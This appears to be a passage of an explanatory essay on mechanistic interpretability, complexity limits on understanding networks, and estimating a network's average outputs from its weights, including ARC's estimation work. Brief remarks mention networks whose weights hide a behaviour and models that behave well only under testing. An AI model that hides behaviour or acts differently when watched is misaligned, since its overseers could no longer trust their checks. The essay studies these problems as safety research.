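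No one has proofs like these for a commercial language model. The best-known attempt to trace the steps inside one is Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes attribution graphs, diagrams of how a model arrived at a particular token. The researchers applied the method to a small 18-layer model and to Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Single neurons make poor building blocks for such a diagram because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's ReLU-type layers using features, which are units that are rarely active and often correspond to something people can name. Training rewards the transcoder for reproducing the layers' outputs and for using few features at a time. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which the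 researchers expect on the order of a hundred to be active at any token.

If the transcoder fully replaces the layers it imitates, errors build up. In the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's about 50% of the time. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would differ on ordinary text.

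To study a single prompt, the researchers remove the mismatch by hand. They add the transcoder's errors back in as separate items, and they hold the attention weights fixed at the values they had on that prompt. The remaining connections between features are then linear, so the influence of one feature on another is

influence = activity of the first feature × strength of the connection

and the influences arriving at a feature add up to its total input. A full graph can have millions of connections. A pruning program typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains, but what remains may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

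One prompt ended with "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the 18-layer model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph showed three paths, one from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group. Each path ran through features for producing that word's first letter to a feature for producing "DAG". The researchers check such graphs by changing a feature's activity and seeing whether the other features and the output respond as the graph implies. The effects were generally in the direction the graphs implied, with some deviations. These tests matter because the corrected copy is built to match the model on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

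The method leaves much of the computation unexplained. The error items have no inputs in the graph, so the graph can't explain them. A graph also shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the attention step moved it. In the acronym example, the word "National" had almost no visible effect, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acted mainly through attention. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added explanations of attention to the graphs. It is hard to establish how often a graph is useful, but according to Knowledge Atlas, an online collection of research notes, about 25% of prompts yield satisfying insight.

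An attribution graph also describes a run that has already happened. To predict behaviour on new prompts, researchers would need to know which paths recur. They can read connections that hold across all prompts from the transcoder's weights, but many of these are hard to interpret because unrelated features interfere with each other. Ameisen and colleagues managed to interpret them for the addition of small numbers. Without more such results, an attribution graph gives a hypothesis about similar prompts that researchers still have to test by running the model. This testing is necessary because a slight change in format can make a component do worse, as it did for the Chinchilla components.

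### When any network fits any algorithm

The claim that a network "implements" an algorithm depends on a definition of "implements". Many researchers use causal abstraction, which requires a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. Changing a variable in the algorithm must then have the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. This condition resembles the one for a valid coarse-graining of a cellular automaton, but it also covers states that someone has altered.

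Suppose the proposed algorithm adds three numbers by first computing s, the sum of the first two. On the input (1, 2, 3), s is 3 and the answer is 6. On (4, 5, 6), s is 9. If we set s to 9 in the first run, the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher makes the same swap in the network by copying the part of its internal state that is supposed to hold s from the second run into the first. If the network also gives 12, it passes this trial. The share of trials it passes is its interchange-intervention accuracy.

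A network rarely keeps a variable like s in one neuron, so the researcher has to look for a transformation of the network's internal state that separates s from everything else. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this transformation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs. One of the assumptions is that the internal state is different for every input. The state then still contains the whole input in scrambled form, and a sufficiently complicated transformation can unscramble it and compute s itself, in which case the researcher would be wrongly crediting the network with that computation.

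The problem also appears in practice. In one test, a language model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with the name of the person who receives the drink. Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm for this task to untrained models with random weights and reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. They also matched it to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task.

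Most researchers allow only linear transformations, and the proof doesn't apply under that restriction. But this assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some of it in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They did find that simpler transformations were enough for a perfect match as training went on. A match can therefore still be evidence of what a network has learned, as long as researchers report how complex the transformation had to be.

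The original claim of mechanistic interpretability offers a partial remedy. If an account is supposed to be shorter than the weights, its length should include the transformation, and a transformation that performs the whole computation itself will be long. Compact proofs penalize such a transformation in a similar way, because a proof has to include every calculation it relies on. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations, however researchers found them, because the proofs test accuracy and simplicity together.

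### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, argues that researchers have spent too much effort understanding parts of huge models and too little fully understanding slightly complicated ones. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, grouped into four families that each have their own simple task. Depending on the task, a network outputs either a position in a sequence or a number, according to the documentation of candle-mi, a software library that can run the networks.

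ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read one number at a time and update a small set of neurons after each. ARC counts an explanation as complete only if it yields a good mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy.

The smallest network that ARC describes has 10 weights and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. Its possible inputs divide into six regions, and the output is a linear expression in each, like the four cases of the loan network. The answer is always right in four regions, but in the other two the network compares the numbers using multipliers that differ by about one part in 2,048, which implies one error in roughly 13,000 inputs. ARC measured almost exactly this rate, and sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to find it.

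ARC also measures, in bits, how much coincidence an explanation takes as given. One bit is as surprising as a fair coin landing heads. The explanation of the 10-weight network uses 14 bits for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons in the four easy regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC considers an explanation complete if its total is no larger than the number of bits training used to select the network. It thinks the total here, 40 bits, plausibly meets that standard.

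ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands a network with 32 weights, which takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. It has not been able to fully explain the next network it studied closely, which has 432 weights, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time.

Part of its method is clear. Two of its 16 neurons keep track of the largest number so far. If we call them p and q, their approximate rules for each new number x are

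p ← ReLU(p + q)
q ← ReLU(x − p − q)

where both updates use the old values. Starting from zero, the sequence 3, 5, 4 gives (p, q) = (0, 3), then (3, 2), then (5, 0). The sum p + q is always the largest number so far, and q shows how much the latest number raised it. Three more neurons use these two to work out the maximum, but two of them leave out one earlier number. This helps because the maximum falls only when the omitted number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest.

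ARC used this idea to hand-build a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time. But the trained network has only 16 neurons, and most of the 11 that ARC has not explained connect to many others. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those in its own design, and it could not use what it knew to produce a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy. Checking every linear region is no longer feasible, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC says that for most of the larger networks in the collection, even an estimate as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation would be a major breakthrough.

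## What hardness proofs show, and how typical the hard cases are

ARC may have failed to explain its 432-weight network because it lacks the right idea, or because no efficient method exists. Computational complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, can sometimes settle such questions. Its results on neural networks are usually about the worst case. They show that no efficient method works for every network, but they don't show that the networks people train are among the hard ones.

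A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in at most about nᶜ steps, where n is the length of the input and c is a constant. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, since a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for everything in NP. P-complete problems are the hardest in P to speed up with extra processors, because a highly parallel method for one would give a highly parallel method for everything in P. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Nobody has proved that NP-complete problems lie outside P, or that P-complete problems have no highly parallel methods, but most specialists believe both.

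### One output: shallow passes and long loops

A transformer has the same number of layers however long its prompt is, so a forward pass is a shallow computation. We can describe such computations exactly with circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that these circuits can solve with a fixed depth and at most about nᶜ gates, where n is the length of the input and c is a constant. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the numbers inside it have at most about log n bits for a prompt of n tokens.

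The proof replaces each part of the network with a small circuit and joins the circuits. As Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, the circuits include majority gates because attention averages over all n tokens. The assumption about precision is reasonable, since log₂ n is only about 20 for a million tokens and real models use 16 or 32 bits. The conclusion also doesn't depend much on this assumption. With a fixed number of bits the class is even smaller, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far more precision than anyone could use in practice.

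Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and you have a list of swaps. You can find the ball by following it through the list one swap at a time. Few specialists expect TC⁰ to equal NC¹, a class that contains it. If the two differ, no single forward pass of this kind can find the ball for lists of every length. A particular model may still get every short list right, because the theorem is about what happens as the list grows.

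This limit on the network helps anyone trying to predict it, because a single pass can't contain the long chains of steps found in Wolfram's irreducible systems, where each step depends on the one before. But the limit doesn't provide a shortcut. Merrill and Sabharwal also constructed a transformer that evaluates any TC⁰ circuit written in its prompt, so a faster way to predict that transformer would be a faster way to evaluate all those circuits.

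A generation loop can follow the ball because the model can write down the ball's position after every swap. If the ball starts under cup 2 and the swaps are 2–5, 1–5 and 3–4, the model writes 5, 1, 1. In experiments on four arithmetic problems, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) found that transformers could represent solutions to the three inherently step-by-step problems only when they wrote out intermediate steps.

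*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that a transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine by generating t tokens, one after another. Each token records one step, including the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved along its tape. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the network adds up the moves so far, finds the last time the machine was in the same place, and retrieves the symbol written then.

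The difficulty is that attention computes averages instead of sums. If the machine is at position 2 after two moves and again after four, the averages are 2/2 and 2/4, which don't match. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore form the list (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i), where x is the position and i the number of moves, and rescale it to length 1, using a kind of step that transformers already contain. Both visits then give (2, 1, −2, −1)/√10, so attention can match them.

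The construction shows what loops can do in principle, using hand-picked weights and an idealized form of attention. If the number of passes can be any fixed power of n, loops solve exactly the problems in P. These include P-complete problems, such as deciding whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C". A highly parallel method for computing the last token of every such loop would give a highly parallel method for every problem in P, contradicting the standard conjecture that no such method exists.

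*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) reaches a related conclusion without relying on any conjecture. For any reasonable number of passes r(n) ≥ n and any ε > 0, loops with about r(n)^(1+ε) passes can solve problems that no transformer can solve with a constant multiple of r(n) passes. With r(n) = n² and ε = 0.1, for example, some loops of about n^2.2 passes cannot be replaced by a loop of about n² passes, even one with different weights.

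The proof starts from the known result that Turing machines can solve more problems in t⁹ steps than in t³. This is enough to separate loops of t passes from loops of t⁹. To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues pad the input with meaningless symbols. Suppose a problem takes n⁴ passes on an input of length n. If we pad the input to length N = n², those n⁴ passes equal N². If a small increase in the number of passes solved no new problems at one level, padding would extend that equality to the next level, and eventually t⁹ passes would solve no more problems than t, which is impossible. The theorem still allows shortcuts that save a constant factor, and much larger savings on particular problems.

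A language model that generates tokens in a loop can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the loop's length or the memory it can use. Whether the model will ever produce the token that ends its answer is then undecidable, because an algorithm that could always determine this could also determine whether any Turing machine halts. This doesn't affect deployed models, because their answers have a maximum length.

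### All inputs: a logic puzzle made of ReLUs

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines verification as deciding whether some input that meets one condition gives an output that meets another, "unsafe" condition. For a language model, even the ten-token prompts are too numerous to check one by one.

But verification can be easy even when a network has infinitely many possible inputs. For the loan network, a four-line table gives the sign of the output for every input. There is probably no equally good method for every network, because ReLUs can encode logic puzzles.

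In the puzzle called satisfiability, we have to make every clause in a list true by choosing which variables are true and which are false. Each clause joins three terms with "or", as in "a or b or not c". The puzzle is NP-complete. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can compute everything it needs:

NOT(x) = 1 − x
OR(x, y, z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)
AND(c₁, …, cₘ) = ReLU(c₁ + … + cₘ − (m − 1))

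Suppose the clauses are "a or b or c" and "not a or not b or not c". If all three variables are 1, the first clause gives 1 − ReLU(−2) = 1 and the second gives 1 − ReLU(1) = 0, so the output is ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0. If only a is 1, both clauses give 1 and the output is ReLU(2 − 1) = 1.

If we count an output of 1 as unsafe, an unsafe input exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore give us a fast method for every problem in NP. Anyone can check a proposed unsafe input by running the network on it, so verification is also in NP, and therefore NP-complete.

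One loophole remains if the inputs can be fractions, because setting every variable to ½ satisfies every clause of every puzzle. We can close it with a second output that adds up

½ − ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(½ − x)

over all the variables. Each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If "unsafe" also requires this second output to be zero, only genuine solutions count.

Aggregate quantities can also be hard to compute exactly for the same network. If we feed it random 0s and 1s, its average output is the share of choices that solve the puzzle. In the example, six of the eight choices work, so the average is 0.75. If we could compute such averages exactly, we could also tell whether a puzzle has any solution, so computing them must be at least as hard as solving the puzzle. Approximating them is much easier. With 10,000 random inputs, sampling usually comes within one percentage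 point of the true share, however many variables there are. But if a puzzle with 100 variables has exactly one solution, the average is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and sampling will almost certainly give zero. The hardness proof therefore applies to exact values and very rare events, and leaves open whether a calculation from the weights can beat sampling on ordinary averages.

### Finding the part of a network that matters

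One search problem in reverse engineering is to find a small sufficient circuit, a group of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when the other neurons are removed. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that deciding whether a network has such a circuit of at most a given size is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. This is true even if the circuit only has to work for one input.

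One of their proofs uses the problem of finding k people in a crowd who all know each other. They build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. The network has a sufficient circuit of k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 neurons exactly when such a group exists. For a group of three, that is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyzed many more questions of this kind in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. In the table, "fast" means that the problem is in P, and "hard" means that a fast method would prove that P equals NP.

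| Question about a network | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most a given size? | Hard | Hard, probably more so |
| Can removing a few neurons change the output? | Hard | Hard |
| Can copying a few neurons' values from another run reproduce its output? | Hard | Hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any few neurons from a chosen group? | Hard, but manageable if the group is small | Hard, but manageable if the group and the input are small |
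| Which neurons respond strongly to every example in one set and to none in another? | Fast | Unknown |
| What is one sufficient circuit, with one neuron that it can't do without? | Fast | Unknown |

Finding a small sufficient circuit is probably harder when it must work for all inputs, because even checking a proposed circuit then means comparing it with the network on every input. Making the network shallower doesn't remove the difficulty. Settling for a circuit close to the smallest doesn't help much either. Under standard conjectures, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. Allowing occasional errors doesn't avoid the problem. The proofs leave open whether a fast method could guarantee a circuit at most, say, twice the smallest size.

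Asking a weaker question reduces the difficulty more than accepting an approximate answer to the original one. The last question in the table is easy because the whole network reproduces its own output, while a network with all its neurons removed normally doesn't. So if we remove the neurons in a fixed order, there must be a point at which removing one more stops the network from reproducing that output. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 20 tests for a network of a million neurons.

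The resulting circuit may contain many components it doesn't need. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Six components feed into an exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The first component is x₂ and the other five cancel out, so the network outputs x₂. The second and third components are both x₁. A circuit made of the first three components works, and removing any one of them breaks it, but removing the second and third together does not. A program that tests one removal at a time will therefore stop at these three components, although the first alone is enough.

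Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why automated searches sometimes find circuits that pass tests on one dataset but fail on other inputs. The searches run in polynomial time, so they probably solve the easier problem, even when their users want the harder one solved.

Under standard assumptions, cryptographers can also build networks whose weights hide a behaviour from every efficient method of reading them.

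### What the proofs leave open about training

Theorists have proved much less about predicting a training run. With the data, starting weights and number of steps fixed, a run is a finite calculation, so its result can be derived. Each update depends on the one before, much as each token in a generation loop depends on earlier tokens. But the theorems about loops rely on weights that someone chose to imitate a Turing machine, while ordinary training starts from random weights and follows the gradient on real data. Some runs even have a complete shortcut, such as those of the deep linear network whose learning curve has a formula.

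Finding the best possible weights for a dataset is NP-hard for many kinds of network. This doesn't settle whether we can predict the outcome of training, because gradient descent doesn't have to find the best weights, and we only need to predict the weights it does find.

### Hard networks and trained networks

The network that encodes a logic puzzle is hard to verify because someone chose its weights for that purpose. A worst-case proof needs only one such family of networks, so it doesn't show what share of trained networks are hard to verify. An average-case analysis would require a distribution of networks, and nobody has a formula for the distribution that training produces.

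Satisfiability is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, yet engineers routinely use programs that solve large instances of it. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating some of the hard circuit questions into satisfiability problems to make use of these programs.

They still defend worst-case analysis, because researchers know little about the structure of trained networks. They accept that training might produce networks whose circuits are easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it, since current methods often give conflicting results or find circuits that don't work as expected. This evidence is fairly weak, because a poor method can fail on an easy problem too. The modular addition network also had structure that made it easier to study. Nanda and colleagues found its five frequencies without a general method for finding the smallest circuit in any network.

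Verification tools estimate the range of each part of a network separately, which works well on some networks and badly on others. Suppose we want to prove that the loan network approves everyone with an income x₁ between 1 and 2 and a debt x₂ between 0 and 0.4. Its formula is 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(0.5·x₁ + x₂). The first ReLU is at least 0.6 and the second is at most 1.4, so the output is at least 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2. This doesn't prove approval, because an output below zero would be a refusal. The true minimum is 0.3. The estimate is lower because it combines the worst value of each ReLU, and no single applicant produces both.

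If we split the applicants at an income of 1.5, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.05 for the lower group and 0.8 for the upper one. Both are positive, so the network approves everyone in the range. Better bounds reduce the number of splits needed, but in the worst case it still grows exponentially.

Hadad and colleagues applied a leading verifier, α-β-CROWN, to image-recognition networks that are standard test cases in this field. To check a circuit, they joined it to the full network so that both received the same picture, then checked whether the two outputs could differ by more than a set amount. The guarantee covered every small change to chosen pictures, an infinite set of inputs. Circuits that other methods had found by sampling could fail this test after extremely small changes. But the guarantees cover only pictures close to the chosen ones, and image classifiers don't have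 the long generation loops of a language model.

Speculative decoding provides some of the best evidence that a language model's typical outputs are easier to predict than the worst case. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model then checks all of them in a single forward pass. This is possible because a transformer can process many tokens at once when they are already given.

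Suppose the small model gives a token probability q and the large model gives it probability p. The program accepts the guess with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. At the first rejection, it discards the later guesses and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave too little probability, in proportion to the shortfall. If the large model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the small model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the program accepts 0.7 + 0.1 = 80% of guesses. It replaces the other 20% with the second token, which therefore appears 10% + 20% = 30% of the time, matching the large model's probability.

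If the program accepts each guess with an independent probability of 80% and the small model makes four guesses at a time, each pass of the large model produces on average

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.36

tokens. A text of a million tokens then takes about 300,000 passes of the large model in sequence. At an acceptance rate of 50%, the average falls to 1.94 tokens and the text takes about 516,000 passes. The technique pays off only if the small model is right often enough to make up for its own running time, so its wide use in commercial systems is evidence that much of what large models write is predictable at a fraction of the cost. It doesn't contradict the theorems about generation loops, which allow savings of a constant factor and concern the hardest loops.

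Speculative decoding is weaker evidence that we can predict the outputs that matter most for safety. Many tokens are easy to guess because grammar or the preceding words nearly determine them. Whether a model refuses a dangerous request may depend on the first word of its reply, and a small model could get that word wrong while guessing nearly all the others correctly. The large model also has to check every guess, so the technique speeds up generation but doesn't identify the correct guesses in advance.

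Some hard cases come from the prompt, regardless of how the model was trained. A user can ask a model to solve a logic puzzle with 200 variables, or to follow a long program step by step. If the model always answers correctly, predicting its answers is as hard as solving the problems, though the predictor can use an ordinary solver and ignore the weights. If the model sometimes makes mistakes, the predictor also has to know when it will make them. Attackers search for inputs on which a model behaves unusually, so its behaviour on typical prompts is a poor guide to what they will find.

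## Whether calculating from the weights can beat running the network

Hardness proofs rule out a fast method of computing a network's exact average output that works for every network. But sampling, which means running the network on random inputs, isn't exact either. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a mechanistic estimate, which is calculated from the weights, comes closer to the true average than sampling does for the same amount of computation.

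If a network's outputs have variance V, the average of N sampled outputs has a typical error of √(V/N), so one more correct decimal place takes a hundred times as many runs. When the input to a single ReLU follows the standard bell curve, V is ½ − 1/(2π), or about 0.341, and reaching a typical error of 0.01 takes about 3,400 runs. The loan network's output varies more, with V about 3.6, so the same accuracy takes about 36,000 runs. The formula from the opening section gives the loan network's average output as 0.3989 × (2√2 − √1.25), or about 0.68, without running the network.

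### Why a second layer is harder

That formula works because the input to each ReLU follows a bell curve. The ReLU's output doesn't, since half of its values are exactly zero. The smallest network that has this problem is

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂))

The difference inside the outer ReLU has an average of zero and a variance of 2 × 0.341 = 0.682. If it followed a bell curve, the average output would be √0.682 × 0.3989 = 0.329. The true average is 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.282. The estimate is 17% too high because a quarter of the differences are exactly zero, which wouldn't happen with a bell curve.

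In wide networks this error is much smaller. Suppose the outer ReLU receives the sum of 128 such differences, each with its own two inputs, divided by √128 to keep the variance the same. The distribution of a sum of many independent contributions is close to a bell curve, so the estimate of 0.329 is wrong by only about 0.0001. But neurons in a real network share their inputs, which makes their outputs depend on one another. A good estimate has to account for these dependences as well as the departures from a bell curve.

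### Passing a summary from layer to layer

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called cumulant propagation. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network that alternates weight matrices with a function such as ReLU. The method starts with a summary of how the inputs are distributed and updates it at each layer, instead of sending individual inputs through the network.

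The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances, as in

average of X·Y = (average of X)·(average of Y) + covariance of X and Y

A third-order cumulant of a single variable measures how lopsided its distribution is, and a fourth-order one measures how common extreme values are. Every cumulant above the second order is zero for a bell curve, so these cumulants describe how a distribution differs from one. In the two-neuron example, the fourth-order cumulant is 0.559, and correcting for it lowers the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313, which removes about a third of the error.

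The method starts from the known distribution of inputs. In the standard bell-curve case, every average is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0. Multiplying by a weight matrix W changes the averages μ and the table of covariances Σ exactly:

μ → W·μ
Σ → W·Σ·Wᵀ

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The ReLU step needs an approximation. In the version that tracks only averages and covariances, the method treats the numbers entering the ReLUs as bell curves with the right averages and covariances. It can then calculate each neuron's new average and variance from a formula, and it uses a simpler rule for the covariance between two different neurons i and j:

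new covariance ≈ cᵢ·cⱼ·(old covariance)

Here c is the probability that a neuron's input is positive. In the loan network, each of the two brackets is positive half the time, and their covariance is −0.5, so the rule estimates a covariance of −0.125 after the ReLUs. The true value is −0.112.

The rule is the first term of a longer sum, which comes from a Hermite expansion. This rewrites a function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another under a bell curve. For a standard bell-curve input, it begins

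ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5·z + 0.199·(z² − 1) + …

Stopping the series at any degree gives the polynomial of that degree with the smallest average squared error. Adding the squared term changes the loan network's estimated covariance from −0.125 to −0.112, which matches the true value to three decimal places.

The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 second-order cumulants and about 17 million third-order ones, counting repeats, so each increase in K greatly increases the computation required. When K is 3 or more, Wu and colleagues store the largest table of cumulants in a compressed form, which reduces the work by a factor of about n, the width of the network.

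They also found that the method's accuracy depends on where it approximates. The covariance between two different neurons is usually small, on the order of 1/√n, so leaving out later terms of the sum does little harm. A neuron's variance does not shrink with width, so they calculate it separately. With this change and another that tracks one extra total when K is odd, the mean squared error falls as 1/nᴷ. When they removed both changes, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

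### How much computation it saves

One forward pass takes about n² operations per layer, and sampling needs about 1/ε² passes for a typical error of ε, so its total cost is of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs only about n/ε². That is a factor of n less, but the theorem has several conditions:

- The weights are independent random draws from a bell curve with variance 2/n, as in a network before training.
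- The number of layers stays fixed as the width grows.
- The squared error ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.
- The function between the layers is a polynomial. Wu and colleagues believe the proof can be extended to functions such as ReLU.

The guarantee is an average over random networks, so the method can do worse on a particular one. The theorem also leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't show how wide a network has to be before the method beats sampling.

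Wu and colleagues ran the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer and compared its estimates with averages over about 17 billion (2³⁴) samples. With two hidden layers, its mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same number of operations, and with four, about 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, sampling did better once K reached 4. Spreading the samples more evenly improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

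Each layer adds another approximation, so the calculation becomes less accurate as the network gets deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows roughly as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. At K = 3, doubling the depth would therefore make the squared error eight times larger. Sampling avoids this buildup of approximation error because it runs every sample through the actual network.

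The comparison counts arithmetic operations, not running time. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the new method often takes longer than sampling because nobody has seriously tried to optimize it for computer hardware.

The method has a larger advantage for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLUs in a network with four hidden layers with a test that gives 1 if the incoming number exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They compared K = 3 with 5,695 samples, which took a similar number of operations. If the true probability is one in 570,000, there is about a 99% chance that none of the 5,695 samples will contain the event, and sampling will estimate zero. If one sample does contain it, the estimate will be 100 times too high. At probabilities this low, the mechanistic estimate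 had a typical error under 30%. It continued to beat sampling and three other methods until the probability was nearly 100 times lower.

### A contest on deeper networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that runs programming contests, are now comparing the two approaches in a public contest. Entrants in the contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, write programs that estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks from their weights. Each program has a fixed budget of operations and may use samples, calculation or both. ARC strongly expected the best possible programs to avoid sampling entirely.

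So far, sampling has done better. The best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. For Phase 2, the organizers chose networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep to make cumulant propagation more competitive. This makes the depth-to-width ratio L/n eight times smaller, so the conjectured error at K = 3 is 512 times smaller. Phase 2 submissions close on 17 October 2026.

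*A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's summary of the published entries written with the help of a language model, offers some explanations. One team found that the advantage of the organizers' K = 3 program over sampling fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32. With this scale of random weights, each layer passes on errors in the averages at nearly full size, so errors accumulate across all 32 layers. Another contestant cut the squared error of the K = 2 method to about a third by multiplying its estimates by 0.992, a number nobody has derived from the equations.

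Many of the better published entries ran the network but used its structure to choose the inputs or correct the results. In these networks, doubling the input doubles the output, so the effect of an input's length can be calculated exactly and only its direction has to be tested. Two teams independently chose the same 66,048 directions, which are evenly spread in a precise mathematical sense. Another team identified neurons that were almost always on or almost always off, and used its samples on the rest.

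Calculation can also correct for an unlucky sample. Suppose a neuron in the middle of the network is slightly more active in the sampled runs than its calculated average. If its activity tends to rise and fall with the final output, a program can lower its estimate of that output accordingly. One team used this method to reduce the variance of its estimate by a factor of about 2.4.

The top-ranked contestants had published nothing when the summary appeared, so the summary may omit the best ideas. Even so, Phase 1 shows that ARC's existing method is not good enough for deep networks of this width, even when their weights are random.

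### The matching sampling principle

ARC's more ambitious claim is that some mechanistic method can always do about as well as sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls this the matching sampling principle. For every kind of network, there should be an estimator G that takes the weights θ, some advice π about the structure of that particular network, and an error tolerance ε. It should run in about the time of 1/ε² forward passes and satisfy

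(G(θ, π, ε) − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

This is the accuracy that 1/ε² samples would give on average. The advice can't be much longer than the list of weights, but it doesn't have to make sense to a person.

It would be cheating for the advice to contain the answer. To prevent this, ARC divides the input into two parts, c and x. The estimator has to find the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and its accuracy is averaged over many such choices. For a language model, c might be the topic of a prompt and x its exact wording. The advice must be the same for every c and is too short to list all the answers.

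ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is that an estimator must never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs and a rough argument gives an average output of 0. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator must give 100/2¹⁰⁰ unless the advice it is given includes a reason why the other inputs should also produce 1. This rule is strange for an ordinary network but makes more sense for one that might behave well only when someone is testing it.

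The argument for the principle is that a large departure from a simple estimate must have a cause. For example, a simple estimate might give an average output of 0.5 for a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs when the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. ARC considers two possible causes. The first is that parts of the circuit may share inputs, as in "(a and b) and (b and c)", which is true for 1/8 of inputs, although treating the two brackets as independent gives 1/16. The advice could describe this overlap. The second is that only ten of the 100 inputs may matter, and the average over their 1,024 combinations may happen to be 0.49. The advice could list the ten inputs, and the estimator could check every combination.

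This argument makes the principle plausible but doesn't prove it, because it assumes that any structure that matters has a short description. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the principle is a bold claim. It implies, for instance, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

If the principle is true, ARC expects mechanistic estimates to be much better than sampling for trained networks, because trained networks have more structure to use. Suppose a disaster requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, about three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the disaster directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. But if the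 analysis is wrong and the conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

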